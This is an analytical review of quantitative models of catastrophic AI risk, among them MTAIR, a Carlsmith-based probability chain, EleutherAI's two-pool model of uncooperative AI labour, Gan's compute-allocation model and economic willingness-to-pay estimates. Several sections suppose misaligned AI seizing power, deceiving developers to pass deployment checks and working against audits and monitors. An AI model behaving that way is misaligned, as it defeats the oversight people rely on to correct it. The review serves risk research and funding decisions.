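In 2021, a team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander set out to map the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. Their project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), extended a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn two years earlier. The map's inputs include progress in hardware and neuroscience, and the competition to build AI that matches people at most tasks. These feed into questions about how such AI might arrive, how suddenly its abilities might grow, and whether training might give it goals of its own. The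 map's outcomes include two kinds of catastrophe, one in which a misaligned AI or group of AIs seizes a decisive advantage and one in which people gradually lose control. A separate module covers research agendas and affects whether developers can align an AI in advance or correct it as they go.

The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing decision models and running Monte Carlo simulations on them. They planned to ask experts for probabilities, let users replace these with their own, and calculate results such as the chance that a given approach would prevent a catastrophe. Users could then have seen, for instance, how faster hardware progress would change the payoff from an alignment strategy. This would have been close to an estimate of the value of solving a problem.

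The map's arrows would have made that calculation difficult. In MTAIR, an arrow means that information about one node should change the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. But to force an alignment method to "solved", an analyst needs arrows that represent causes. Otherwise the result could include the same bias as in the A/B example, where solved futures looked better than they should.

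The MTAIR project completed the map but not the decision analysis. In 2021 the quantitative part was still largely a plan. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial software version that can take probability estimates, but the project had not yet collected those estimates or used them to compare decisions. It produced no estimate of the value of solving or the value of information.

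### Six probabilities and many experts

The project's first model with numbers covered a much smaller area. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) turned a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into an interactive Analytica model, which gives the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, normally by 2070. Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems: AI with advanced capabilities that can plan and that understands its strategic position. The model lists seven conditions for a catastrophe:

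1. It is feasible to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building ones that don't seek power in misaligned ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look useful.
4. Developers build and deploy misaligned systems anyway.
5. These systems are capable of causing a large global catastrophe.
6. The human response fails to stop them from taking over completely.
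7. Having taken over, they destroy or severely curtail humanity's potential.

The model condenses the list slightly, to six steps. The user enters a probability for each step, and the software multiplies them. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the user must estimate the fourth, for example, assuming that alignment is hard.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had asked several AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Their answers let the modellers separate each reviewer's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen from the disagreement between reviewers. A reviewer's six answers multiply to a single probability, which expresses that person's uncertainty, and the spread of these probabilities across reviewers expresses their disagreement. To model this disagreement, the modellers fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers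 to each question, drew answers at random from the six curves, and multiplied them.

| Estimates used | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Sample inputs shown in the article | 0.37% |
| Carlsmith's own | 5% |
| Median of the reviewers | 9.15% |
| Curves fitted to the reviewers' answers | Half of experts below 1%, a tenth above 15% |

(Elsewhere the article puts a tenth of experts above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent.)

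The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A median of 9.15 percent means that about half of the reviewers who gave a full set of answers were above that figure, yet the fitted curves put half of all experts below 1 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from drawing the six answers independently, which can combine one reviewer's answer about incentives with another's about alignment. The modellers acknowledge that real answers are unlikely to be independent, so their curves may describe a spread of opinion that no actual group of experts holds. The reviewers' median also leaves out those who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem.

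The model also shows that disagreement can lower the median risk while barely changing the mean, so a reader who looks only at the median could easily mistake disagreement for safety. When the modellers started from Carlsmith's 5 percent and made each of his six estimates more uncertain, the median risk fell to about 0.75 percent, but the mean barely moved. The pseudonymous writer Froolow had already pointed out the drop in the median. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. If everyone gives each step a probability of 0.5, the risk is 0.25. If instead half of the experts say 0.1 and half say 0.9 for each step, and their views on the two steps are unrelated, a quarter of them arrive at a risk of 0.01, half at 0.09, and a quarter at 0.81. The median is then 0.09, but the mean is still 0.25.

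A funder who wants the best expected outcome needs the mean, so greater uncertainty of this kind gives no reason to relax. The rule behind the example is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where the covariance, cov, is zero if views on the two links are unrelated. If the experts who say 0.9 for one link also say 0.9 for the other, half of them arrive at 0.01 and half at 0.81, and the mean rises to 0.41. By treating the answers as independent, the 2023 model may therefore understate the average risk that its reviewers would assign.

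The model calculates neither a value of solving nor a value of information. It does not include a decision that information could improve, although the modellers suggest that the spread in someone's beliefs indicates how much new evidence might change them. Setting the third probability to zero reduces the risk to zero simply because the model multiplies the probabilities together.

A smaller change to the third probability would not be reliable either. At a workshop on the model, participants pointed out that even if alignment is hard, some careful developers may manage it, and their aligned systems could help defend against misaligned ones. The later probabilities therefore average over different worlds, some with aligned defenders and some without. Progress on alignment would change that mix, so a user who lowered only the third probability would leave the later ones out of date. Several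 participants wanted to split the third condition into how hard it is to build aligned systems and how likely it is that someone builds misaligned ones.

### Extracting networks from text

Building such a model by hand takes days or weeks, which limits how many experts' views anyone can compare. In his master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to speed this up with language models. In the first stage of his system, AMTAIR, a language model reads a text and lists the events and what influences what. A person can check this structure before the second stage, when the software turns it into questions about probabilities. The language model answers these from the text, using stated numbers where there are any and otherwise interpreting words such as "likely".

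The thesis's chapter *AMTAIR* starts with a textbook example in which rain or a sprinkler can wet the grass. AMTAIR recovered all three events and the three links between them. The published results give a 0.448 probability that the sprinkler is on and a 0.322 probability that the grass is wet. The conditional probabilities listed beside them imply 0.322 for the sprinkler and about 0.453 for the grass, so the two published figures seem to be swapped.

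Meyer then applied the system to Carlsmith's report. The software generated more than 100 questions about probabilities, and the resulting network had 23 nodes and 29 links. Permanent human disempowerment has a probability of 0.208 in the network and leads to an existential catastrophe 95 percent of the time, and it is the only cause of one. This implies a risk of about 20 percent, which is inconsistent with the 5 percent that the network lists from Carlsmith. Another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, summarises Carlsmith's argument with six probabilities that multiply to 6.4 percent, but also gives the total as 5 percent. A simple automatic check would catch errors like these. They matter for setting priorities because an intervention that removed three quarters of the risk would lower it by about 4 percentage points from a baseline of 5 percent, but by 15 points from a baseline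 of 20 percent.

To see how much people agree on the same task, Meyer had two people independently extract a network from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. The appendix *Bucknall Case Study* reports that they found the same main causes and pathways, but their probabilities differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. The 2022 paper gives few numbers, so they had to interpret phrases such as "may intensify". The test covered only two people and one paper, but it suggests that much of the precision in an extracted network comes from the person or tool that extracted it.

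Meyer reports no measured error rate for AMTAIR. He writes that its probabilities for Carlsmith's report fell within the range of human interpretations, but he doesn't give the comparison. The thesis's figure of 70 to 80 percent structural accuracy is a guess at what would make the system useful, and a figure of 80 percent of human accuracy is also hypothetical. Accuracy is hard to measure partly because an argument has no single correct extraction to compare against, a problem Meyer discusses in *The Validation Frontier*. He calls the validation preliminary and recommends the system for uses where experts check its output.

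AMTAIR comes closer than the earlier models to valuing an intervention. Meyer illustrates this with a rule requiring developers to certify an AI system as safe before deploying it. He assumes that the rule cuts the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and reports that the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 to about 1.2 percent. This is a rough value of control for one policy, but it is little more than the result of multiplying a chain of probabilities. Cutting any probability in the chain to between one and two sevenths of its value would reduce a 5 percent risk to between 0.7 and 1.4 percent. The result depends mainly on the assumed effectiveness of certification, which Meyer bases on regulation in other fields.

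The extracted network also gives a reason to doubt that a single number can describe the effect of a certification rule. In it, developers with strong incentives deploy a system 75 percent of the time if it isn't deceiving them and 90 percent of the time if it is. A certification test would presumably work worst on a deceptive system, so a model that lowered both figures equally would overstate the rule's effect.

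Meyer describes how one might begin to calculate a value of information. If a policy worked only when the difficulty of alignment was below 0.3 on some scale, and experts disagreed over whether it was 0.2 or 0.4, that disagreement would be worth resolving before anyone adopted the policy. He does not calculate a value of information himself, or the value of solving alignment.

### Missing routes and missing feedback

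Critics object that a list of conditions for disaster leaves out other ways to reach it. Participants in the workshop on the 2023 model came up with several that fit Carlsmith's steps poorly. People might voluntarily hand over power to a system that seemed aligned, or an AI might take control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing the large-scale damage that the model includes as an intermediate step. Other catastrophes might involve no power-seeking AI. Each missing route makes the calculated risk too low and makes solving one of the listed problems look more decisive than it is.

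Multiplying the probabilities of everything that must go right can instead overstate the risk. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks alignment is extremely hard, argues that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Multiplying their probabilities gives a low chance of survival, but leaves out the ways people might survive without a plan, as they have with earlier dangers.

The 2023 modellers reply that it is uncertain which of the two kinds of chain to use, and they propose building both and comparing them. At the time, they had built only the Carlsmith model, so they could not yet make the comparison. They also suggest shortening Carlsmith's chain to three questions: when AI reaches human level, how hard alignment is, and how likely a misaligned system is to take over. A shorter chain has fewer places where a route could be left out. In the existing model, users can make a cruder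 correction by mixing its result with a general judgement, based on evidence such as the track record of past predictions about technology or extinction, and choosing how much weight each gets. This may make the overall probability more reasonable, but it adds no route on which an intervention could act.

Feedback is harder to add because the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. An AI accident might lead to stricter rules, for example, which would make the next accident less likely. A network can represent this only if the modeller gives events dates and repeats the nodes for each period. The two people who extracted Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument struggled most with its passages on how AI development and international rivalry drive each other. In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer concedes that networks simplify such processes, but argues that a formal model makes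 its omissions visible, that modellers can add detail where it turns out to matter, and that other methods can represent the dynamics. Visible omissions are an advantage over an informal argument, but the thesis includes no test of Meyer's further claim that formal models outperform intuition on complex risks.

Later work has applied similar methods to narrower questions. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* presents nine probabilistic models of cyber attacks that use AI, following the example of the American nuclear regulator, which published the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety in 1975. Cyber attacks are common enough that forecasters can check at least some of their estimates against events, unlike estimates of a takeover by superintelligent AI. Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) propose a method for using probabilistic models in AI risk assessment and try it in a proof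 of concept.

One reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that asking cybersecurity experts directly about the total harm would probably give a better estimate than combining their answers about each step. That may well be true, but a funder can use the network to compare interventions by changing the steps each one affects. With only an overall estimate, the funder would have to ask the expert for a new one for each intervention.

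## What do models that run through time show?

AI development has several feedback loops, which a Bayesian network can't contain. Stronger AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and they can make those successors easier or harder to oversee. A dynamic model follows such loops through time. The modeller writes a rule for how fast each quantity changes given the current values of the others, and a computer calculates their later values from a chosen starting point.

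Loops affect the value of solving a problem because a small improvement can compound and a solution may be worth far more in one year than in the next. Modeling them also requires more assumptions. According to the forum post *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, simulation is useful for "what-if" questions, but a model of AI development and international governance rests on so many uncertain claims that its results are somewhat arbitrary. That warning applies to both 2026 models below, which give different answers about when safety work is worth most.

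### Two pools of AI labour

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, modelled what happens as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. David Johnston, the main author, divides AI labour into a cooperative pool, which tends to produce successors that people can oversee and correct, and an uncooperative pool, which tends to produce successors that they can't. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a mature audit, using better tools than today's, would flag it. He divides labour by task, so a system that misbehaves on 5 percent of its tasks contributes 5 percent of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

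The model measures outcomes by the share of AI labour that is uncooperative. EleutherAI calls a future high-risk if that share ends above 10 percent, a threshold it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The model covers who keeps control, but not whether people use that control well.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 0.05 at the start |
| h | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 at the start |
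| k | Leakage: the rate at which people and cooperative AI accidentally produce uncooperative AI | 0.062 |
| r | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
| f | Fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed | 0.28 at the start |

With these symbols, and the same leakage rate for people and AI, the gross production of uncooperative labour is

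G = k(1 − q + h) + rq

The first term is leakage and the second is propagation. Detection and repair intercept a fraction f of both, which leaves

U = (1 − f)G

Total new production is

T = (1 − q) + h + rq − 0.7fG

The last term is there because some repairs, such as blocking a bad output, throw the work away, while others turn it into cooperative work. EleutherAI guesses that 70 percent is lost. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new production:

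q′ = 1.75(U/T − q)

The prime means the rate of change per 2.7-fold (approximately) growth in AI labour. The 1.75 sets how quickly new systems replace old ones and does not affect the share's final value. Human labour stays fixed while AI labour grows, so h′ = −h.

The fixed fraction f has its own equations. Developers document problems (d) and then fix them (s), while other problems remain hidden (e):

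f = s/(d + s + e)

d′ = c(1 − q + h)/T − ρd − d

s′ = ρd − s

e′ = c₀ + acq/T − e

Here c is the productivity of monitoring and ρ (central value 1.27) is the speed of repair. Hidden problems grow because larger and more complex systems are harder to check (c₀) and because uncooperative labour works against detection (a, central value 2). The final −d, −s and −e appear because EleutherAI measures each stock relative to AI labour. A fixed stock of repairs therefore counts for half as much each time AI labour doubles.

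The starting values come from thin evidence. OpenAI's monitors and Google DeepMind's simulated audits suggest that current systems misbehave in a few percent of cases, and EleutherAI uses these results to set an observed rate of 2.5 percent. It assumes that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, which makes the true rate 5 percent. It chooses the leakage rate that would keep the share roughly where it is today.

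### Why the share rises to 25 percent

On the central path, with no change in policy, the uncooperative share rises from 5 percent and settles near 25 percent.

The equations show why the uncooperative share stops at 0.25. By then AI labour far exceeds human labour, so h is close to zero. Leakage contributes 0.062 × 0.75 = 0.047 and propagation contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.297. Detection and repair intercept about 19 percent of this, leaving 0.241. Dividing that by total production of 0.961 gives 0.25, so each new generation has the same uncooperative share as the last.

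Leakage accounts for 88 percent of gross uncooperative production at the start and 16 percent at the plateau. Most of this production comes at first from accidents in ordinary development, and later from misbehaviour inherited from earlier systems.

The uncooperative share is only weakly stable at 25 percent. If it reached 30 percent, about 29.6 percent of new production would be uncooperative, so the share would fall back very slowly. A slightly worse input can stop it from falling back at all. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language companion to the model, warns that small changes to the central path lead to a full takeover.

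People don't lose control at any single moment on this path. If AI labour doubles every five months, it matches human labour after about a year, and nothing special happens then. The share crosses 10 percent about 1.4 years after the match, but takes more than five years to cross 20 percent. Many of the sampled futures go wrong faster. Among runs that end above 20 percent, a quarter cross 20 percent within about five months of AI labour matching human labour.

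### Four partial solutions

EleutherAI finds four changes, any one of which would bring the central path just under 10 percent. Each is a partial version of the "solved" switch, applied to one input.

| Change | What would have improved | Uncooperative share if the change were taken to its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half the leakage | Cooperative systems produce fewer uncooperative successors by accident | Falls towards zero |
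| Propagation about 30 percent weaker | Misbehaviour carries over less from one generation to the next | About 5 percent or less |
| Three times as much monitoring | Developers find more of the misbehaviour | About 5 percent |
| Six times faster repair | Developers fix known problems sooner | About 8 percent |

EleutherAI gives the limits for propagation and repair, and the other two limits follow from its equations. Faster repair helps only up to a point, because developers can only fix what they have found. Once the stocks settle, f equals the observed fraction multiplied by ρ/(1 + ρ). If developers observe half of all misbehaviour, even instant repair would fix only that half.

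Halving leakage cuts the final share by more than half, from 25 percent to just under 10. With fewer accidents, the uncooperative pool has less to build on and does less to hinder detection. A static chain of probabilities would not capture this compounding.

Funders can bring about some of the four changes more readily than others. EleutherAI treats lower leakage and weaker propagation mainly as good luck, meaning that the world turns out to be easier than its central estimate. Developers can pay for monitoring and repair, and the model's results suggest roughly tripling investment in safety. A breakthrough in alignment would presumably drive leakage towards zero, but EleutherAI has no historical data for estimating its cost.

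Much more effort is needed if leakage is much higher than the estimate. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a system that EleutherAI translates into a leakage rate of 0.9. At that rate, developers would need 30 times the monitoring productivity and 30 times the repair speed to hold the uncooperative share at just over 10 percent.

### How many futures would a partial solution rescue?

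EleutherAI also ran a Monte Carlo simulation that draws seven inputs at random, and 35 percent of the runs ended below the 10 percent line. It does not report how many of the other runs any of the four changes would bring below the line. Its results for those changes cover only the central path, where every other input is held at its central value. Estimating the value of solving a problem would require running every sampled future twice, once with the problem solved and once without.

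The published ranges limit how much halving AI leakage could help. In 82 percent of the runs, leakage comes from a range between 0.006 and 0.22 in which every doubling is equally likely, and in the rest it is higher. Halving leakage can only make a run safe if its leakage is between one and two times the highest level that would be safe in that run. Whatever the other inputs are, no more than about 16 percent of runs fall in a band that wide. Halving leakage makes the central path safe, but it could raise the share of good futures from 35 percent to about 51 percent at most.

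The simulation also tests whether observed misbehaviour is a useful warning sign. The chance of a good outcome is 35 percent overall. It falls to 29 percent if observed misbehaviour is above today's level when AI labour matches human labour, and rises to 60 percent if it isn't. The same test separates the futures better when AI labour is five times human labour, with chances of 22 percent if misbehaviour is above today's level and 79 percent if it isn't. But every good path has a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely, so low observed misbehaviour can't prove that things are going well.

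### What the two-pool model leaves out

EleutherAI lists many faults in its model, some of which raise the estimate and some of which lower it. The largest is that the model treats all misbehaviour observed today as self-propagating, when hardly any of it is. EleutherAI assumes this because it expects misbehaviour to get better at reproducing itself as AI does more of the work of building AI. If only a tenth of the misbehaviour ever becomes self-propagating, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5 percent instead of 25.

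The model also holds leakage constant, although alignment may get harder as systems take on more ambitious goals. It treats each pool as uniform, so it can't show the traits that spread best gradually taking over. Letting leakage and propagation vary lowers the share of good runs from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on how strongly they fluctuate. Bad periods may be impossible to reverse, and good periods add little lasting safety to offset them.

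EleutherAI found support for one of the model's implications. When Anthropic rescored older AI models with newer audits, it tended to find more misbehaviour than before, as expected if monitoring improves while the AI models stay the same. This supports the model's account of detection, but almost any account in which audits improve would imply the same result, and it isn't evidence about propagation. Johnston himself puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions, because they are very sensitive to leakage and propagation and he has poor estimates of both.

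### One planner and a fixed stock of compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At "full speed", capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. A regulator wants to lower the probability that people permanently lose control of AI, but may reduce service to customers by only a limited amount and delay progress by no more than 12 months.

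The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the length of this period, 18 months at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over the period, and four equations connect it to the danger:

Pace of capability = φ(F) × √(research share × total compute)

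Monthly growth of safety knowledge = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(safety share / 5%)]

Hazard per month = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−knowledge)

Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better AI does research faster. Total compute doubles every six months. State risk comes from having a system of a given capability in use, so it builds up month by month. Step risk comes from training a more capable system and depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a follow-up using the same model, gives an example of converting hazard into probability. A 1 percent monthly hazard lasting a year adds up to a total hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent.

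In the second equation, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from studying the systems they already run. The other half comes from dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up total learning by only about a fifth. Both kinds of learning add to knowledge, which lowers every later hazard by the same proportion, and 0.69 units of knowledge halve them.

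The level of risk is an input to Gan's model. Gan takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's example and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that probability to 40 percent. Treating the 40 percent figure as the result of such a pause is Gan's own assumption.

Danger rises steeply near the end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same equations, calculates that one month at the final rate of hazard would carry about a 70 percent risk. This makes the date of a solution very important. Gan doesn't simulate a sudden and complete solution to alignment, but the baseline equations imply what one would be worth at each date if nothing else changed:

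| Date of a complete solution | Probability of catastrophe | Gain from the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 75 points |
| Month 12 | 15% | 60 points |
| Month 15 | 29% | 46 points |
| Month 17 | 52% | 23 points |
| Never | 75% | – |

Delaying by a year at the start loses 15 points, while delaying by two months near the end loses 23. A model that records only whether the problem is solved, and not when, would produce the same number for all of these cases.

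### When to spend the compute

No regulator can order a complete solution, so Gan asks how best to schedule extra safety compute. In the main case, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. All the schedules below reduce service by that amount, except full speed, which doesn't reduce it at all. None of them slows capability research.

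| Schedule | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% until capability reaches 0.3, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% at capability 0.5 | 51.0% |

Spending more lowers the risk by 17 points, and spending the same money earlier lowers it by nearly 7 more. These are the best schedules Gan's search found, but better ones may exist.

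"Early" could mislead here, because capability rises slowly at first and reaches 0.3 only around month 12 and 0.5 around month 15. The two-stage schedule keeps safety spending high for the first two thirds of the period and cuts it during the last six months, when the danger is greatest.

In the baseline, safety work moves to the early months mainly because customers lose less value when compute is diverted from them then. By the time capability reaches 0.5, a given share of compute is about four times as valuable to customers as it was at the start, because the laboratory has more computers and better models. A smaller reason is that later knowledge has less time to be useful. When capability reaches 0.5, three quarters of the total hazard is still to come, so a unit of knowledge is worth three quarters of what it was at the start.

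That conclusion depends on how safety research uses compute. Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so researchers learn no more from 5 percent of a much larger stock than they did from 5 percent at the start. If the part of safety research that uses compute instead grows with the square root of total compute, the growth of compute no longer favours early spending, although better models and the shrinking hazard ahead still do. The schedule could reverse only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period.

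### Slowing capability research

The regulator could also take the compute from capability research. That would give safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level, but would prolong exposure to state risk. In the baseline, the benefit of the extra time is more than five times the harm from longer exposure, and compute moved from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than the same amount moved from customers. This advantage depends on how productive safety research is, and would disappear if it were less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline.

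Slower capability research also hurts customers by delaying the finished system. Gan therefore finds that whether to take compute from research or from customers depends on how much of the research compute customers can use once capability research ends. The regulator should take some of the compute from capability research if that share is below 63.5 percent, and take it from customers if the share is higher. The threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which is a value judgment rather than a measurement. With larger budgets, slowing research becomes worthwhile even if customers could use all the freed compute. When customers may lose 69 percent of their service, allowing research cuts reduces the lowest risk found from 30 to 21 percent.

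In a separate exercise, Gan considers a regulator who must commit to constant shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan compares 13 possibilities and measures regret, the extra risk from not having known which one was true. With the main budget, and customers able to use all the freed compute, the worst regret is 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would remove all of it, while learning whether safety research is weak would remove none. Safety work that also speeds up capability takes less away from customers, so a regulator who knew about the effect could require more of it. The reduction in regret resembles a value of information, but it is measured in the worst case instead of on average.

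Gan's probabilities of catastrophe are only as reliable as the starting risk of 75 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the best twelve-stage schedule found lowers it to about 14 percent, but the conclusion about who should give up compute stays the same.

### Early effort or lasting effort

The two models lead to different advice because they rest on different assumptions about past safety work. In Gan's baseline, knowledge keeps its full value as systems improve, and the danger ends when the takeoff period does, so early work lowers nearly all the risk there will ever be. In EleutherAI's model, the danger has no end date, and old repairs matter less as AI labour grows. The starting share and the quality of human work at the start don't change where the central path settles. The long-run share depends on the effort kept up in every generation, so a year of monitoring that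 then stopped would leave it near 25 percent unless it led to some permanent improvement.

The models also differ on whether a slower takeoff lowers risk. When Gan doubles the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months and keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, the best twelve-stage schedule lowers the risk to 25 percent instead of 51, because safety knowledge has longer to build up. In EleutherAI's model, a slower takeoff by itself changes only the dates, because monitoring, repair and new problems all keep pace with the growth of AI labour. A slowdown would help in that model only if safety work continued at close to its old speed.

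An extension of Gan's model narrows the gap. If knowledge loses value as systems become more capable, later safety work gains an advantage because its findings have less time to go out of date before researchers need them. The balance between safety and customers could shift towards later safety work in only one of the 13 possibilities, the one where knowledge goes out of date and safety research also becomes more productive.

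A funder's choice between early and lasting effort therefore depends largely on how well today's solutions will work on later systems. The Anthropic audits that EleutherAI used give mixed evidence on this. When the audit stayed the same, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months across successive models, so some progress carries over. But newer audits kept finding misbehaviour that older audits had missed.

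## How much would a society pay to remove the risk?

The models so far score futures mainly by the probability of catastrophe, so a funder can't use them to compare safer AI with other things money can buy. Economists measure both in consumption, the goods and services people use. They compare a future in which society builds advanced AI and accepts the risk with one in which there is no risk but everyone gives up a fixed share of consumption every year. Society's willingness to pay is the share that makes the two futures equally good. It resembles the value of solving in the A/B example, expressed as a price.

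Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make this comparison for a benevolent planner who decides on everyone's behalf. Their scenarios branch at four points, each with its own probability:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives, able to do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂: it takes over society's main decisions.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
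- p₄: its goals start out right, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

Either of the last two leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

"Solved" here means that the AI has the right goals and keeps correcting them. Growiec and Prettner treat AI takeover as necessary for very fast growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner therefore cannot choose fast growth under human control. Takeover does not by itself count as a catastrophe in this model.

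### Three settings

The planner values consumption C, measured as a multiple of subsistence, with the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), or ln C when θ = 1

Extinction has a utility of zero. Risk aversion, θ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. Growiec and Prettner consider θ = 1.5 realistic.

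The baseline discount rate is 3 percent a year, so a benefit 23 years away counts for about half as much as one today. In the baseline, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and by 30 percent a year after one, doubling every 2.3 years.

With that discount rate and that growth, the largest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept in exchange for fast growth depends almost entirely on θ:

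| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The steep drop in acceptable risk between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 comes partly from assuming that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. The published results imply this figure, which looks like a rich country's annual consumption per person in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, people that far above subsistence already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so fast growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 50 times subsistence instead, the same equations would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent.

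### One price worked out

To calculate the payments, Growiec and Prettner set θ to 1, because at higher values the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything to make it safe. This also shortens the calculation. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction as soon as it takes over.

1. Today's consumption has a utility of ln 47,000, or 10.76. Growth adds 0.30/0.03 = 10 to the discounted average, for a total of 20.76.
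2. Extinction loses all of this, so a 10 percent chance of it costs 2.076.
3. Giving up a share λ of consumption for ever costs −ln(1 − λ).
4. The two costs are equal when 1 − λ = e^(−2.076) = 0.125.

The planner would therefore give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove the risk. The sacrifice is less severe than it sounds, because the remaining eighth grows by 30 percent a year and would match today's consumption in about seven years. The choice of subsistence level also matters less here. With today's consumption at 50 times subsistence, the planner would still give up 75 percent of consumption.

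Growiec and Prettner put the most stress on their result for a much smaller risk. They set p₃ and p₄ to 1 percent each, with the second kind of failure causing extinction after 50 years, and find that the planner would still give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year. The lowest figure across all their growth and discount rates is 12 percent, and the figure at 3 percent discounting and 30 percent growth is 25 percent.

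These figures assume that takeover is certain and that the two failures together make the risk about 2 percent. Growiec and Prettner link the result to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is known for very low estimates of the danger. But their illustration of his view, which uses their own numbers, gives takeover only a 0.5 percent chance, which lowers the total risk to 0.01 percent. At that risk and the same settings, the payment falls from 25 percent of consumption to about 0.14 percent. This would still be roughly $27 billion a year for the United States alone.

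### A price is not a return

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society is vastly underinvesting in safety research, since it spends almost nothing compared with what the planner would pay. Willingness to pay alone doesn't support that conclusion because, like the value of solving, it assumes that success is certain. Their model has no equation linking research spending to the level of risk.

Suppose the same payments buy a research effort that may fail. If it works, it removes the whole 10 percent risk, and if it fails, it changes nothing. The planner pays either way. The most the planner should pay then depends on the chance of success:

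| Chance that the research works | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 3% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

The risk is the same in all four rows. If the research had no chance of working, the planner should pay nothing, no matter how large the risk is.

Willingness to pay is the most a society should spend to remove the risk. If a solution cost 0.1 percent of consumption, the planner should pay that and keep the rest. Two programmes that aim at the same risk would bring the same benefit if they succeeded, so a funder can't use the size of that benefit to choose between them. Willingness to pay does show that a small chance of success can be worth a lot of money, but a funder still needs to estimate what the next dollar would achieve.

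### Jones's model of spending

Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the roughly $10 million at which American regulators value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. This calculation does not depend on the welfare of future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

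In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the $100,000 calculation "incomplete so far" because it leaves out how well the spending works. His formula for the best share of GDP to spend, s, has three factors:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. Jones regards an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent as cautious. With those values, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

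The full model allows for diminishing returns and for risk that no amount of money can remove. In the baseline, extinction has a 1 percent chance of happening at the end of a ten-year period. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part:

Remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years' worth of GDP spent)

Jones then solves for the share of GDP that leaves people best off:

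| Assumptions | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
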